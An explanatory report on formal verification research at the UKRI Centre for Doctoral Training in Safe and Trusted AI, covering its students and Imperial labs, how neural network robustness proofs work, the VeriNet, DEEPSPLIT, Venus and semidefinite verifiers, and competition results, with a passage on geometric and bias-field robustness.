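# Formal verification research at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

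## The Centre, its verification researchers and what they try to prove

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a British PhD programme led by King's College London in partnership with Imperial College London. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for five yearly intakes from 2019. Some of the Centre's students work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Several verify neural networks, the learned models behind image recognition and chatbots. Others work on agents, programs that must stay safe over a sequence of actions.

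The PhD lasts four years. Each student registers at King's or Imperial, depending on where the main supervisor works, and trains with a cohort that started in the same year. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* lists courses in model-based techniques and in the philosophy and ethics of AI, a group project with industrial partners, a hackathon and a yearly retreat. The intakes grew. STAI CDT has profiles of 11 students from the first cohort, and 20 students joined the fifth in October 2023, according to STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023). King's College London's *PhD Studentship*, an advert for the 2024–25 academic year, gives a total of more than 60 students across the five cohorts.

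Those five were the funded ones, and the Centre no longer seems to be recruiting. For a while it continued to take "aligned" students, who join the cohort and its training but are funded from elsewhere. The last call appears to be the one in STAI CDT's *Apply Now*, for one aligned place on auditing AI writing assistants, starting in June 2025. King's College London had hoped for a successor, and UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023) lists Elizabeth Black's bid for a new centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). STaR-AI was not among the twelve AI centres that UKRI announced it would fund that autumn. King's now runs STaR-AI as its own doctoral programme, with new verification techniques among the possible projects.

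The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) at Imperial still tells applicants that it takes PhD students every year, "including through" the Centre, but this is probably out of date, since there is no matching open call. The Centre remains active. STAI CDT (2026) reported in September on a public exhibit about training AI to stay safe, run by two of its students.

### Why a symbolic AI programme does verification

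The Centre's official focus is symbolic AI, meaning techniques that represent a system and its behaviour in an explicit language such as logic. The Centre calls an AI system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". Formal verification can provide such assurance for a system with an explicit model, because a computer can check the model against a logical formula. Software and hardware engineers have used this method for decades.

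Neural networks are a less natural fit for symbolic AI because nobody writes down their rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs look right. Once training stops, the network is a fixed formula in which every number is known, so researchers can reason about it as they would any other formula. Both the requirement and the proof can be symbolic even though the network is not, which probably best explains why much of the verification work from a symbolic AI programme concerns systems that are not symbolic.

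The Centre names "logic and verification" as one of the two universities' strengths, alongside automated planning, computational argumentation and a few others, but does not define verification as a separate research theme on its official site. The students in the table are grouped together by subject, and another reader of the Centre's output might include different students.

### The researchers

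Two Imperial groups account for seven of the eight. SAIL, formerly Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS), is Alessio Lomuscio's lab. The Formal Methods in AI Lab (FMAI) is Francesco Belardinelli's, and FMAI Lab's *Current members* lists Belardinelli as deputy director of the Centre.

| Student | Cohort | Group or senior co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henriksen | 2019 | SAIL (Lomuscio) | Proving and improving the robustness of neural networks |
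| Ben Batten | probably 2020 | Imperial, with Lomuscio | Guarantees for neural networks, including under geometric changes to an image |
| Benedikt Brückner | 2021 | Imperial, with Lomuscio | Neural network verification |
| Maria Stoica | 2022 | SAIL (Lomuscio) | Monitoring networks in use for unfamiliar inputs |
| Atri Sharma | 2023 | SAIL (Lomuscio) | Verifying and training robust models, including ensembles of decision trees |
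| Alexander Goodall | 2022 or 2023 | FMAI (Belardinelli) | Shielding agents that learn by trial and error |
| Jessica Lally | not stated | with Milad Kazemi and Nicola Paoletti | "What if" questions about decisions under chance |
| Omar Adalat | 2024 | FMAI (Belardinelli) | Temporal logic for safe learning agents, alone or in groups |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The Centre rarely states who supervises whom. SAIL has announced Henriksen, Stoica and Sharma as members, whereas the evidence for Batten and Brückner is a PhD in the Centre and joint papers with Lomuscio. Batten's year is inferred from the name's absence from the Centre's 2019 and 2021 lists and from a verification paper Batten had published by 2021. FMAI dates Goodall's PhD from 2022, but STAI CDT's *Alexander Goodall presents paper at ECAI 2023* puts Goodall in the 2023 cohort. For Lally, the table lists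 only co-authors.

Stoica's work on monitoring is a borderline case of verification research. In an interview with I-X, Imperial's AI initiative, Stoica contrasts monitoring with verification, which often takes substantial resources to run and may examine a model's behaviour only after the fact. A monitor runs alongside the network while it is in use and flags inputs that look unlike the training data, but it proves nothing about the network in advance. The work is still relevant to verification because a proof about familiar inputs is little help when the network receives an unfamiliar one.

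The table could also have included two students whose projects were described as verification but whose papers are mostly about other topics. Henrik Aslund came to SAIL through the Centre in October 2019, together with Henriksen (SAIL, *Three new PhD students join the group!*, 2019). Aslund's project was to use verification techniques to tell safe exploration from unsafe exploration in learning agents, but the only paper with Aslund's name in STAI CDT's *Publications* is a 2023 workshop paper on detecting and mitigating AI deception. FMAI gives Matt MacDermott's topic as "Model checking agents that learn", but MacDermott's papers are mostly about causal models of agents and their goals.

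Lomuscio was an organiser, a supervisor and the founder of a company. STAI CDT's *People* calls him "founding Deputy Director" and I-X calls him "founding co-director"; both titles refer to the same early leadership, which he has since left. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio traces his work from a 1999 PhD on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, through automatic checking of multi-agent systems in the 2000s, to machine learning models from about 2015. So SAIL was already verifying learned models when the Centre took its first students. Among the lab's public tools, MCMAS checks models of multi-agent systems, and the later Venus and VeriNet verify neural networks.

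In 2021 Lomuscio launched a spin-out company, Safe Intelligence, to bring these techniques to industry. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, reports a first funding round of £4.15 million, with Lomuscio as chief technology officer and Steven Willmott as chief executive. The intended uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft. Silverman gives the example of an autopilot landing at sunset. An ordinary test tries the light of one sunset, while the company's platform is meant to cover the full range of lighting changes a sunset could create. Henriksen, the Centre's first graduate, went to work full-time at Safe Intelligence after defending a thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks (STAI CDT, 2023).

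Because the students, lab and company are so closely connected, this report credits a result to the Centre only when one of the Centre's students is an author or the paper acknowledges grant EP/S023356/1, the number given in the Centre's publication list. Other work from SAIL is credited to the group. This rule is generous to the Centre, since a student can be an author without the idea being theirs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, counts because Goodall is its third author, though the first author, Edwin Hamel-de le Court, was a postdoctoral researcher in Belardinelli's lab.

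### What they try to prove

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score per class, such as "cat" or "dog". The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant to get a sum z. It then applies a simple function to z, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

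Without that small kink at zero, all the layers together would amount to one linear formula, too simple to recognise a cat. The kink also gives each unit two possible states, passing its sum on or sending zero, so a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations of states. The network is linear and easy to analyse on any single combination, but the number of combinations makes the whole network hard to analyse.

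Networks that score well on ordinary images can still fail when their inputs change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give the wrong answer. Noise, changing light or a worn sensor can cause similar errors without an attacker, and Henriksen gives these problems as the reason to care about robustness.

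To prove that such failures cannot happen, one first has to say precisely what "such failures" are. A specification does this in two parts: a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must satisfy on all of them. The specification that comes up most often in this work is local robustness. Take an input x that the network classifies correctly as class c, and a small number ε that limits the allowed change. Write f<sub>j</sub>(x) for the score the network gives to class j. The network is locally robust at x if

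$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad f_c(x') > f_j(x') \ \text{ for every } j \ne c.$$

The expression ‖x′ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single number in the input. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to one hundredth of the full range. The formula requires the correct class to keep the highest score under all of these changes.

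The property is local, meaning that it concerns one image and its close neighbours, so a proof for one photograph of a cat does not show that the property holds for another. Researchers therefore usually run a verifier on a batch of images and report how many it found a proof for. The formula covers a rotation, or a shadow across half the image, only if the change is small at every pixel. Otherwise, such changes need their own specifications. For agents, the specification must also cover behaviour over time, as in "the car never leaves the road".

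Testing cannot prove a property like this one, although a single failed test is enough to disprove it. If each pixel in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by current standards, can move by at most one of its 256 grey levels, then each of the 784 pixels has up to three possible values, which makes about 10<sup>374</sup> images. If brightness can vary continuously, there are infinitely many. A million passed tests leave nearly all of them untried, and an adversary looks for the ones that the tester missed. Newcomb and Ochoa judge testing insufficient for this reason, among others, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of the field.

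A toy network shows how a proof gets around the counting problem. Let the input be a single number, x = 0.5, with ε = 0.1, so that x′ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x' - 0.4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.6 - x').$$

The correct class always scores 0.5 and the wrong class scores h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>. A tester would try 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and so on, and see the right answer every time. A proof uses the largest value each unit can take. The first unit is largest at x′ = 0.6 and the second at x′ = 0.4, and each equals 0.2 there, so the wrong score can never exceed 0.4. That is below 0.5, so the property holds for every number in the range, including those the tester did not try.

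If the correct class's score is 0.3 instead, the property still holds, because one unit rises exactly as the other falls, so their sum is always 0.2. But the argument from the extremes shows only that the sum is at most 0.4, which is not below 0.3, so it can't settle whether the property holds. The 0.4 comes from adding the two units' maximums, which no input can produce together.

Researchers call a verifier sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample. The method of extremes is sound because whatever it proves is true, but incomplete because it fails to prove some true properties. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "don't know" for every question is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, sometimes more than anyone is willing to wait for, so a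 complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open. An open question from either kind of verifier is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

A good verifier therefore has to be sound, leave few questions undecided, and run quickly on networks large enough to be useful. Speed on large networks is the hardest of these to achieve. In his STAI CDT student profile, *Benedikt Brückner*, Brückner says that existing algorithms often scale too poorly to verify large state-of-the-art networks at all.

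## Proving that a neural network's answer cannot change

The toy proof failed because it added two maximums that no single input can produce together. Most neural network verifiers address this by starting with bounds that are quick to compute, tightening them, and dividing the problem into cases if the bounds are still too loose. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that the leading methods of the time were special cases of this scheme.

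### A proof from start to finish

Take a network with one input x, anywhere from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The property to prove is that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. In an image classifier, f would be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class, and the property would be that f stays below zero.

The verifier first works out the range of each unit. The first unit receives x and outputs a value from 0 to 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and outputs a value from 0 to 0.5. The largest f these ranges allow is 1 − 0 = 1.0, which is too high because x would have to be 1 for the first unit and at most 0.5 for the second.

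The next step keeps track of x. A unit whose input is always positive, or always negative, is just a straight line over that range and needs no approximation. Both units here can go either way, so the verifier relaxes them. The standard choice, which Ehlers introduced in 2017, encloses the kinked graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

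$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The first unit's upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the second unit outputs at least max(0, x − 0.5). So f is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5), which peaks at 0.75 when x = 0.5. Every constraint is a straight line, so a linear-programming (LP) solver can find such a peak quickly, even with thousands of variables.

The bound is still above 0.6, but the solver has also produced a possible counterexample, x = 0.5. The real network outputs 0.5 there, so the point does not violate the property. If the property had been f ≤ 0.4, the same point would have been a real counterexample and the search would be over.

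The next step is to split the inputs into two cases. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero and f = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, so f is at most x − max(0, x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5. The second unit could still be active or inactive in this case, but its relaxation is tight enough to prove the bound. The two cases cover every input and f stays below 0.6 in both, which completes the proof.

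In the worst case, a verifier has to split every undecided unit, and each split can double the number of cases. Most progress in this field comes from finding bounds or splits that keep the number of cases far below that.

### VeriNet

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) presented the verifier VeriNet in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* at the European AI conference ECAI. The paper acknowledges the Centre's grant, but the work started before the doctorate, because Henriksen (2019) had already submitted a master's thesis with the same title, supervised by Lomuscio.

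An LP that includes every unit of a large network is slow to solve. VeriNet instead uses symbolic interval propagation, which passes a formula in the input variables through the network layer by layer, so the final LP needs only the inputs and a few constraints. VeriNet bounds each undecided unit between two parallel lines, the triangle's upper line and the lower line uz/(u − l). It carries the lower line forward and records the gap between the two as that unit's error. Later layers multiply the errors by their weights, as they do with the formulas.

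On the toy network, the lower lines give x/2 − (x − 0.5)/4 = x/4 + 0.125. The first unit's error adds at most 0.5, and the second unit's error can only lower the result, because f subtracts that unit. So f is at most x/4 + 0.625, or 0.875 at x = 1, which is a looser bound than the triangle's 0.75. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound only to 0.75 for positive x, so the proof needs a second split. VeriNet needs more splits, but its bounds take much less computation.

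The errors also show which unit to split. In the toy network, only the first unit's error raises the upper bound, so that is the unit to split. VeriNet does the same on a large scale. It ranks units by how far their errors lower the right class's score or raise the scores of the classes not yet ruled out, then splits the top-ranked unit. Neurify, the closest earlier tool, split units layer by layer, starting from the first layer.

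VeriNet's other new component handles false alarms. When the LP solver returns a candidate counterexample that the real network classifies correctly, VeriNet runs a gradient search from that point for a real one nearby.

This search made a large difference on networks that were not robust. Henriksen and Lomuscio ran VeriNet and Neurify on three fully connected networks of 48 to 1,024 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Of 1,350 cases, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and most of the rest timed out in both tools after an hour. VeriNet found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify timed out on several. On safe cases that needed splitting, VeriNet was typically about ten times faster.

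The larger networks were convolutional, a design common in image recognition. The table gives VeriNet's results on 50 images for each ε. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | ε | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs | 2 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| | 10 | 1 | 6 | 43 |
| | 15 | 0 | 19 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, 56,384 ReLUs | 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
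| | 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |

At ε = 5, VeriNet proved 42 of the MNIST images safe and Neurify proved 37. Neurify could not handle the CIFAR-10 network. As far as Henriksen and Lomuscio knew, no complete method had verified a larger network.

The values of ε are almost certainly in grey levels out of 255, since the paper mentions a switch to a 0–1 scale only for a separate experiment. The CIFAR-10 network was large for its time, but the proofs for it would then cover only changes of a fifth of a grey level or less, which are too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. VeriNet proved nothing for changes of half a level.

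VeriNet also handles the sigmoid and tanh functions, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU. It is still sound for these but no longer complete, because splitting a curve never produces straight lines.

### Choosing better splits

VeriNet's score counts only what a split does directly to the final bound. But splitting an early unit also narrows the ranges of later units, which gives those units better relaxations. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, published in 2021, added an estimate of this indirect effect. In simplified notation, the score of a unit h is

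$$s(h) = s_{\text{dir}}(h) + \sum_{k} \alpha_{hk}\, s(k),$$

where s<sub>dir</sub> is the direct effect, k runs over the units in later layers, and α<sub>hk</sub> estimates the fraction of k's error that disappears after a split on h. Suppose the input to k can reach 2, and h's error accounts for 0.5 of that. Then α<sub>hk</sub> is 0.25, and h gets credit for a quarter of k's score. The calculation starts from the last hidden layer, which has no indirect effect, and works backwards.

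DEEPSPLIT also combined VeriNet's propagation with a second method that substitutes formulas backwards through the layers and often gives tighter bounds. It changed how the LP represents earlier splits so that each unit's error takes the same value in every constraint, whereas VeriNet had used the worst error separately in each one.

Henriksen and Lomuscio switched these parts off one at a time on a small MNIST network. The full method solved 75 cases in 32 seconds. Without the indirect score it took 430 seconds, and with the old LP constraints it took 185 seconds. Without the backward bounds it took 5,568 seconds and solved 72 cases. The tighter bounds therefore contributed far more than the splitting rule the paper is named after, at least on this network.

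The main experiments used seven networks and a time limit of 30 minutes per case. On the 0–1 brightness scale, ε was 0.02 to 0.05 for the three fully connected MNIST networks, 0.1 and 0.3 for the two convolutional MNIST networks, and 2/255 and 8/255 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. The baselines were VeriNet, Venus, nnenum, ERAN and Marabou.

DEEPSPLIT proved 109 cases safe and found 68 counterexamples on the fully connected networks. The best results from other tools were nnenum's 107 safe cases and VeriNet's 66 counterexamples, so DEEPSPLIT's gain was mostly in speed. It was 90 times as fast as VeriNet, though that figure compares the time each tool spent on its own fastest cases, which may differ. On the convolutional networks, DEEPSPLIT was about 12 times faster than VeriNet and proved 240 cases safe, compared with VeriNet's 188. ERAN proved 251 safe but found only 3 counterexamples, compared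 with DEEPSPLIT's 42. The comparison left out OVAL, which relies on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs soon became central to the field.

Both verifiers became part of Henriksen's doctoral thesis.

### Venus and mixed-integer programming

SAIL built a second complete verifier, Venus, without any of the Centre's students among its authors. It describes each undecided ReLU exactly, with a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

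$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,\delta, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

These constraints force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that commercial solvers have been refined over decades to handle. The solver does much of the splitting by branching on the switches, whereas VeriNet controls its own splitting.

The drawback is that the program contains every unit. Venus reduces the search by looking for dependencies between units. In the toy network, x − 0.5 cannot be positive unless x is, so one of the four combinations of states is impossible and the solver can skip it. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) also uses the dependencies to choose the splits, so that each remaining problem needs fewer switches.

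### Relaxing the units together

The triangle is the tightest convex shape that contains the graph of a single ReLU. A network's bound can still be very loose, because the triangles describe each unit separately and capture little of how units vary together. Splitting is one remedy, and two of the Centre's students, Batten and Brückner, worked on another, the semidefinite relaxation.

It starts from an exact description of the ReLU that needs no kink or switch:

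$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y\,(y - z) = 0.$$

The last equation makes y equal to either 0 or z, but it multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard to solve. Let v be a list of the number 1, the inputs and all the unit outputs. Every constraint is linear in the entries of P = vv<sup>T</sup>, the table of their pairwise products, so P can be treated as the unknown instead.

The hard part is now the requirement that P be a table of products. A semidefinite relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that w<sup>T</sup>Pw ≥ 0 for every list of weights w. Every table of products meets this condition, since w<sup>T</sup>Pw is then the square of a weighted sum. The condition involves all the units at once, so it rules out some combinations that the separate triangles allow.

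This takes a lot of computation, because each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to n³m + n²m² + m³, where n is the side length of the table and m is the number of constraints. Both n and m grow with the size of the network.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) addresses two weaknesses of the earlier semidefinite method. First, that method could be looser than the triangle, even for a unit whose sign is known. The paper adds the triangle's upper line as an extra constraint, or "linear cut", which makes the new relaxation provably at least as tight as both the triangle and the earlier method. Second, the table P was large. Because each layer depends only on the one before, the paper replaces P with several small tables, each covering two neighbouring layers, and adds constraints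 to make them agree where they overlap. A theorem about sparse matrices guarantees that this loses no precision.

Batten and colleagues tested the method, LayerSDP, on fully connected MNIST networks, using 100 images for each. On one network, MLP-Adv, with ε = 0.1, it verified 91% of the images, compared with 82% for the earlier semidefinite method and 65% for the triangle. It took 160 seconds per image, while the earlier method took 3,974. On a network with 6 layers of 200 units and ε = 0.015, it verified 92%, compared with 60% for the best linear method, OptC2V. LayerSDP did worse on deeper networks, verifying 35% and 42% of the images on two nine-layer networks, where OptC2V verified 38% and 53%.

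*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, continued this line of SAIL's work without a Centre student. It added further linear cuts, and the share of cases certified on networks of about 10,000 units rose from 0% to 82%.

Brückner joined for the next step, published in 2023. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, asked where exactly the relaxed table P can differ from a real table of products. They proved that each ReLU equation leaves at most one harmful direction, given by an eigenvector of the matrix that represents the equation. Call the value of the units along that direction t, and let s be the entry that ought to equal t². The semidefinite condition already ensures s ≥ t², but nothing stops s from being too large. If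 t lies between l and u, a straight line across the top of the parabola supplies the missing limit:

$$t^2 \le s \le (l+u)\,t - l\,u.$$

The gap between the line and the parabola is at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval cuts the largest gap to a quarter of its size. The method repeatedly halves intervals where the mismatch is greatest. This is still branch and bound, but it splits the range of t rather than the sign of a unit. With enough splits, the bound can in principle become exact.

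The table shows the share of 100 images verified and the average time per image in seconds. The ceiling is the share of images on which a standard attack failed, so no sound verifier can exceed it. β-CROWN is a fast branch-and-bound method that uses linear bounds and ran on a GPU.

| Network | ε | Ceiling | LayerSDP | Lan and colleagues | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 91%, 2,036 s | 92%, 2,161 s | 88%, 8 s |
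| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 80%, 260 s | 80%, 284 s | 80%, 0.1 s |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 84%, 6,643 s | 84%, 6,800 s | 76%, 65 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75%, 1,034 s | 80%, 1,379 s | 78%, 238 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35%, 446 s | 47%, 625 s | 69%, 461 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92%, 3,180 s | 93%, 3,875 s | 84%, 190 s |
| CIFAR-10 3×20 | 2/255 | 20% | 17%, 3,663 s | 18%, 5,315 s | 17%, 0.3 s |

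The new method verified at least as many images as LayerSDP on every network, but often only one or two more. It verified more than β-CROWN on five networks, the same number on one, and far fewer on the deepest. Depth seems to be the main weakness of this approach, because the relaxation can be exact for one hidden layer but loosens as layers are added. The method is also slow, taking an hour per image for a network of about a thousand units.

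These numbers are inconsistent with those from 2021, so comparisons within one paper are safer. LayerSDP took 160 seconds per image on MLP-Adv in the first paper and 2,036 in the second, and the plain triangle's share fell from 65% to 7%.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developed outside SAIL, has since applied the idea with less computation. It uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a new linear bound that has one extra parameter per layer and that fast verifiers can use directly.

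### Where the tools stand now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the first edition, VeriNet and Venus each reached the top three in at least one category. For the second, the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented hardware. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists both tools again, with DEEPSPLIT now part of VeriNet. VeriNet came second overall in 2021 and third in 2022.

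α,β-CROWN, which includes β-CROWN, won both times. It grew out of *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which replaced the LP solver inside branch and bound with bound propagation that a GPU can run on many cases at once. VeriNet's 2021 entry ran on CPUs.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Neither VeriNet nor Venus was among the 13 tools. Elena Botoeva, the first author of the original Venus paper, co-wrote Bright, which came seventh. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it.

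The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 of 3,618 problems. Most of the other networks were far smaller. In the language benchmark, the verified network was a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that works on the output of a much larger language model, which the proof does not cover.

Even the best tool can run out of time on moderately sized networks. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the problems timed out, and on one CIFAR-10 network 14% did.

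A proof may also fail to hold for the network as it actually runs, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round after nearly every operation. If the right class wins by a tiny margin, rounding could reverse the answer. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged in 2020 that VeriNet's proofs do not account for this, but said they knew of no case where it had mattered for robustness. ERAN did account for rounding in 2021, using up to 64 times as much computation as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can do so when it runs without a GPU.

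Rounding has since become a practical problem for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance, on a fixed software setup, before it can override another tool's proof. They concede that borderline cases may still give different results on another setup.

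Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. While testing VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio found one in Neurify that could have produced wrong results for convolutional networks. The 2026 competition included 100 problems with known answers to expose such errors. A tool gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

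## Other disturbances, other models, and repairing what fails

The robustness proofs described so far cover small, independent changes to each pixel, but a tilted camera or a shadow changes many pixels together, some of them by a lot. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that robustness to small pixel changes is not enough for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

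Raising ε does not solve this. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, some pixels along its edge go from 0 to 1. An ε large enough to allow that also allows every other possible image, including pictures of other digits, and no useful network gives the same answer for all of them. The Centre's students instead described the disturbance with a few numbers, such as an angle, and worked out how each pixel changes as those numbers vary.

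### Rotating and stretching an image

Batten's method covers rotation, translation (shifting the image), scaling and shearing (slanting it). For example, an image might be rotated by any angle κ from 0 to 10 degrees. For each pixel of the rotated image, the method finds the point of the original that lands there and takes a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. As κ grows, the pixel's brightness follows a curve G(κ), which bends and can have a kink wherever the four nearest pixels change.

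Verifiers work with straight-line constraints, so the method has to enclose each curve between lines. Suppose a pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 at 0 degrees to 0.8 at 5 degrees, then darkens back to 0.2 at 10 degrees. The simplest enclosure is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. DeepG, the leading earlier method, draws one sloping line above the curve and one below. That doesn't help here, because any single line above the curve has to clear the peak, and the enclosed area is as large as before. Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side:

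$$\max_j\,(\underline{w}_j\kappa + \underline{b}_j)\ \le\ G(\kappa)\ \le\ \min_j\,(\overline{w}_j\kappa + \overline{b}_j).$$

With two upper lines, one along each side of the peak, the enclosed area is half as large.

To find the lower lines, the method computes the pixel's brightness at a sample of angles. It then divides the range of angles into two parts and uses linear programming to fit one line for each part. Each line lies as close as possible to the samples in its own part, without rising above any sample in the whole range.

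The lines could still cross the curve between samples. Let v(κ) be the height of the lines above the curve, which should never be positive. The method calculates a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast v can change. On an interval of width h, v can be at most Lh above its value at any point in that interval. If L is 0.1 per degree and the interval is 0.2 degrees wide, one measurement determines v to within 0.02 across the interval. The method again uses branch and bound, this time splitting intervals of angles until it knows the largest value of v to within a set tolerance, 0.01 in the experiments. It then moves the lines down far enough to remove any violation. It handles the upper lines the same way, but moves them up to keep them above the curve.

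With the extra lines, one run of the verifier can cover the whole range of angles. A simpler alternative is to cut the range into pieces and verify each piece separately, but that takes one run per piece.

Batten and colleagues compared one line per side with two, using SAIL's verifier Venus on 50 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table gives the share of images verified on a convolutional network.

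| Change to the image | One line per side | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (10 degrees) | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing (0.2) | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling (1.3) | 0% | 10% |
| Translation (0.15) | 0% | 32% |

The average time per image also fell in all four cases. On a two-layer network the gain was at most 6 percentage points, and on a six-layer network neither version verified more than one image in 50.

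The counterexamples from these runs are less reliable than the proofs. For shearing on the two-layer network, Venus reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with one line per side and 74% with two, and it proved the rest robust. If both runs used the same images, three images had both a reported counterexample and a proof of robustness. Those counterexamples were probably images inside the looser enclosure that no actual shear produces.

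The gain over DeepG's published results was smaller and came mostly from the verifier. For rotations of 30 degrees on MNIST, with the range split into ten pieces, DeepG certified 87.8% of images. Venus certified 90.8% with one line per side and 92.9% with two. For a small rotation combined with a shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2%, while Venus certified 65.0% with one line and 66.0% with two. Each curve is nearly straight over such narrow ranges, so a second line adds little.

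### Training against uneven brightness

A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (Chen, 2020) explains that bias fields often occur in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They can also describe uneven lighting in a photograph. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tested models that plan radiotherapy beams and found that, under bias fields, some produced plausible-looking plans with large errors in the radiation energy.

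Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues had extended VeriNet to verify networks against bias fields in 2021, in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, then trained networks to withstand them. In their experiments, the field multiplies the pixel in row i and column j of an n × m image by a polynomial in its position:

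$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij}\sum_{t=0}^{3}\sum_{g=0}^{3} a_{tg}\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{g}.$$

The constant term a<sub>00</sub> may differ from 1 by up to ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients may differ from 0 by up to ε/15. If ε is 0.4, the field can multiply a pixel in the far corner by anything from 0.2 to 1.8.

For a fixed image, the new brightness is linear in the coefficients, so Henriksen and Lomuscio could add the bias field to the network as an extra first layer that takes the 16 coefficients as input and outputs the altered image. This layer is exact, so it doesn't need the enclosure that rotation requires for its nonlinear curves.

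Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Robust training also tries to reduce the worst loss that any allowed disturbance could cause. Finding the exact worst loss for every image at every step would take too long, so the training uses an upper bound instead.

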